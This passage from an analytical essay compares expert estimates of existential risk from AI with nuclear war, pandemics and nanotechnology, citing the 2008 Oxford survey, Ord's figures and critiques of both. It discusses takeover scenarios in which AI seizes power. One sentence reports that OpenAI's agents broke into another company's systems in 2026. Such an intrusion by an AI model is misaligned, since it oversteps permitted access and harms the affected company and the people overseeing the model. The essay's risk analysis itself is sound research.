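In 2002 Bostrom tentatively ranked superintelligence fourth. In July 2008 the institute he directed at Oxford held a conference on global catastrophic risks and asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers, which the table shows alongside Ord's later estimates.

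| Hazard | At least a billion dead by 2100 (2008 survey) | Human extinction by 2100 (2008 survey) | Existential catastrophe within 100 years (Ord, 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent or unaligned AI | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | Included in a group of "other" risks at 2% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | About 3% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

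The survey's participants also estimated the chance that each hazard would kill at least a million people. AI came seventh out of eight, at 10%, but joint first for extinction. Participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster was less likely than most others but would probably kill everyone if it killed a billion people. They thought a nuclear war on that scale would usually leave survivors. This fits the claims about resistance and finality, which are about how bad an AI disaster would become once it had started.

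Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, and they didn't report the number of respondents. They left out people who skipped a question, but some of them may have meant zero, which would make the medians too high. People who attend a conference about global catastrophes may worry about them more than other experts do.

The survey's hazards also overlapped. A war fought with nanotechnology, for example, could count under two headings. The median for extinction through all wars was 4%, only slightly below the median for AI, while the median for nuclear war alone was 1%. Treating war as a single hazard could therefore give a different impression of how it compares with AI.

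By 2020, Ord ranked AI first among the hazards he estimated separately. He warned that his figures showed only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were cut to a third and the nuclear one tripled, AI would still be about 11 times as risky as nuclear war. The same adjustment for engineered pandemics would put them ahead of AI.

What the AI figure covers is less clear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a response to the book, listed several possibilities besides a machine that tries to seize power, such as an AI that obeys a malicious owner or one that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to help. Ord concentrated on the seizure of power but also mentioned deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of human control. If his 10% includes those dangers, only part of it rests on the difference between an agent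 and a passive hazard.

### Whether the arguments caused the rise

There is some direct evidence that they did. Yudkowsky gave a lecture at the 2008 conference, where the organisers also launched the book containing his chapter. Ord later wrote that *The Precipice* had focused on the "classical threat scenario of Yudkowsky & Bostrom". The arguments clearly shaped the scenario that at least one influential estimator had in mind.

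But AI also rose in the rankings because other hazards fell, for reasons that didn't depend on any new argument about AI. Bostrom had ranked nuclear war second in 2002. Ord gave it a low figure partly because he knew of no scientific account of how an all-out war with current arsenals would cause extinction, and no solid account of how it could end civilisation permanently. Nanotechnology, which Bostrom had ranked first, became less prominent while no one built the replicators people had feared.

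Progress in AI was another cause, especially of the wider public concern. Ord noted that when he wrote the book, the most advanced systems were agents trained to win games against opponents trying to stop them. That made the older scenario easy to imagine. The language models that followed were not inherently agents, so he thought the scenario no longer applied directly. He expected people to turn them into agents, though, and developers have since done so. Governments and the public became much more concerned after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Yudkowsky's chapter had made the argument about 15 years earlier, so the argument can't explain the timing by itself.

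The estimates also came from people who knew one another's work. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* describes Ord as an Oxford academic and an adviser to the organisation, which gives careers advice and put AI first on its own list of recommended problems. A commenter on the response to Ord's book wondered whether anyone else had worked as hard on such estimates, and how close their figures were to his. The author replied that close agreement might mean the figures were about right, or that people had anchored on earlier figures and copied one another's views. The rise in AI's rank from 2008 to 2020 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had reached it.

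### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the idea that AI differs in kind in an essay summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). They thought people should see AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, which can change society enormously without being an independent threat. They said utopian and dystopian forecasts about AI share "a common tendency to treat it akin to a separate species".

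AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's main claims and argues against them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected advanced AI to spread slowly through the economy and AI progress to face strict speed limits. They doubted that superintelligence was a meaningful or achievable goal, and they thought people could keep AI under control without first making sure it shared human goals.

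Each of these claims would lower at least one figure in the four-step calculation. If nobody can build a superintelligence, the first figure is close to zero. Slow progress lowers the third by giving people longer to notice and correct mistakes, and it makes any one mistake less likely to be final. If control works without alignment, a misaligned machine could exist without causing a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about superintelligence and still be right that the overall risk is modest, provided people kept control.

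*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that they infer too much from gradual effects. Even if AI changes society slowly at first, it may not continue to behave like earlier technologies. This criticism is fair, and it resembles Yudkowsky's point that people could build a reactor gradually and then see its activity grow very quickly, but it does not show that AI will make a similar jump.

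Power stations don't look for ways around their safety systems, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. That makes it harder to put AI in the same class as electricity when it comes to containment. But the failure was correctable, like most accidents with ordinary technologies. The incident is evidence against the claim that AI is just another tool, but it provides little evidence about whether AI should rank first among risks.

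A normal technology could also be extremely dangerous, as nuclear weapons are. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about what kind of technology AI is, people would still need estimates of misuse, accidents and war before ranking it low among risks.

### Putting nuclear or biological risk first

People who put nuclear weapons first can argue that the weapons already exist, so a nuclear war doesn't depend on an invention that may take decades or never arrive. Bostrom himself, in EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, named nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and pandemics among the threats that ranked high in the near to medium term.

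The case for ranking nuclear war as high as AI is stronger for somebody who cares mainly about deaths among people now alive. The 2008 medians imply that nuclear war had a 1% chance of killing everyone and a further 9% chance of killing at least a billion people. If a war of the second kind killed 3 billion on average, the expected number of deaths from nuclear war would be about 340 million, based on the 2008 population of 6.7 billion. AI's 5% chance of extinction gives almost the same number. AI would rank higher if the average were below 3 billion, and nuclear war would if it were above. Counting the value of future generations puts AI clearly first, because a nuclear war that left survivors might not prevent those generations from existing.

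Biological risk is harder to separate from AI. Ord thought language models were speeding up the spread of knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen. He considered this an increase in an existing danger, not a new kind. If an AI model helped a terrorist cause a pandemic, both hazards would have contributed, and a list that assigned the disaster to only one would be misleading.

Vold and Harris raised a similar difficulty. They thought AI was more likely to cause extinction indirectly than directly, and considered arms races and AI-based weapons as important as loss of control. They gave loss of control more space in their chapter because it was new to AI. Novelty can be a good reason to research a risk, since people will have studied it less, but a new risk can be smaller than an old one.

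In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the best-known public statement on the subject. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", without ranking the three. People could sign it without agreeing on a probability or believing that AI was more dangerous than the other two. The statement is good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but it does not support the claim that AI ranks first.

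Brookings accepted that misaligned superintelligence would be extremely risky but wanted policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent problems with AI. It argued this partly because the dangerous systems were still remote, so its advice depends heavily on forecasts of slow progress that later developments have weakened.

### What extra effort can change

Even if people agreed on how to rank the risks, they would not know which one to work on. Suppose a research programme would cut the risk from AI by one hundredth. If that risk is 3.6%, the programme removes 0.036 percentage points, and a nuclear programme with the same budget would have to cut Ord's figure for nuclear war by 36% to do as much good. If the risk from AI is only 0.05%, the nuclear programme would have to cut Ord's figure by just 0.5%.

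Participants in the 2008 survey had clearer ideas about what to do about the older hazards. Several suggested reducing nuclear arsenals below the size that could cause an existential catastrophe and making accidental launches less likely. Participants also showed strong interest in defences against misused biotechnology and in systems to detect threats early. Although they had ranked AI joint first on the question about extinction, they disagreed about how to handle it and other emerging technologies, with some wanting to withhold funding and others wanting crash programmes.

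A donation can also achieve more in a field that other funders are leaving. Ord reported in 2024 that the MacArthur Foundation had withdrawn from work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, where it had provided about 45% of the funding, and that experts were having to find other careers. He also thought nuclear risk had risen since he wrote his book. A donor who accepted all of his original figures could still reasonably have chosen nuclear work if a small sum would keep experienced people in the field.

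High estimates of risk may even weaken the case for reducing it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a simple model of humanity's future to show how. Suppose each century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. People who survive this century can then expect a future worth v/r, counting this century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century whether r is 20% or 0.2%, because a higher r also means fewer expected centuries afterwards.

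In a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's site, he gave a version in which the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on. The same cut is then worth fv/r, so someone who thinks the risk is 100 times higher should value the cut 100 times less.

This doesn't change the order of hazards within a century, but it undermines the step from "AI is very dangerous" to "reducing the risk from AI is overwhelmingly important". That step is much stronger if the present danger is temporary, because people who got through one bad century and then faced very little risk would have a long future to protect. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had given one reason to expect the danger to pass when they argued that a successful superintelligence could protect people from other hazards. People who doubt that claim need another reason.

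### Comparing uncertain estimates

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on these figures. It accepts that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but points out that governments still have to set priorities and don't, for example, spend much time worrying about alien invasions. However, a government that ignores the estimates still compares the risks when it decides to spend, say, a hundred times as much on nuclear safety as on AI safety.

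Unreliable estimates can also push poorly understood hazards to the top of a ranking. Suppose five hazards each carry a true risk of 1 in 1,000. Experts understand two of them well and estimate them correctly. They understand the other three poorly, and each of those estimates is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is too high is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. In that case, a poorly understood hazard tops the list with an estimate of 1 in 100, although all five are equally dangerous.

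The highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. People who rank AI first among risks should therefore expect their figure to be too high on average, unless they have already allowed for this. This is a particular problem for AI because past data provide little evidence about the systems people are worried about. Titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that an analysis of deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would measure only current technology. The ranking could still be right. It could also leave a dangerous hazard out of the top place because experts had underestimated it.

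Differences in wording make the estimates even harder to compare. The 2008 survey asked about extinction, while Ord estimated existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive. The broader definition could raise the figure for AI a great deal. It should also have raised the figure for nuclear war, yet Ord's was only a tenth of the survey's, so Ord and the survey's respondents must also have disagreed about nuclear war itself.

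Researchers could compare the risks more fairly by asking specialists in each field about the same outcome over the same period, and by deciding in advance how to count a pandemic or a war that AI had helped to cause. They could also show how much the answers varied, as Sandberg and Bostrom did by plotting every response as a dot beside the median.
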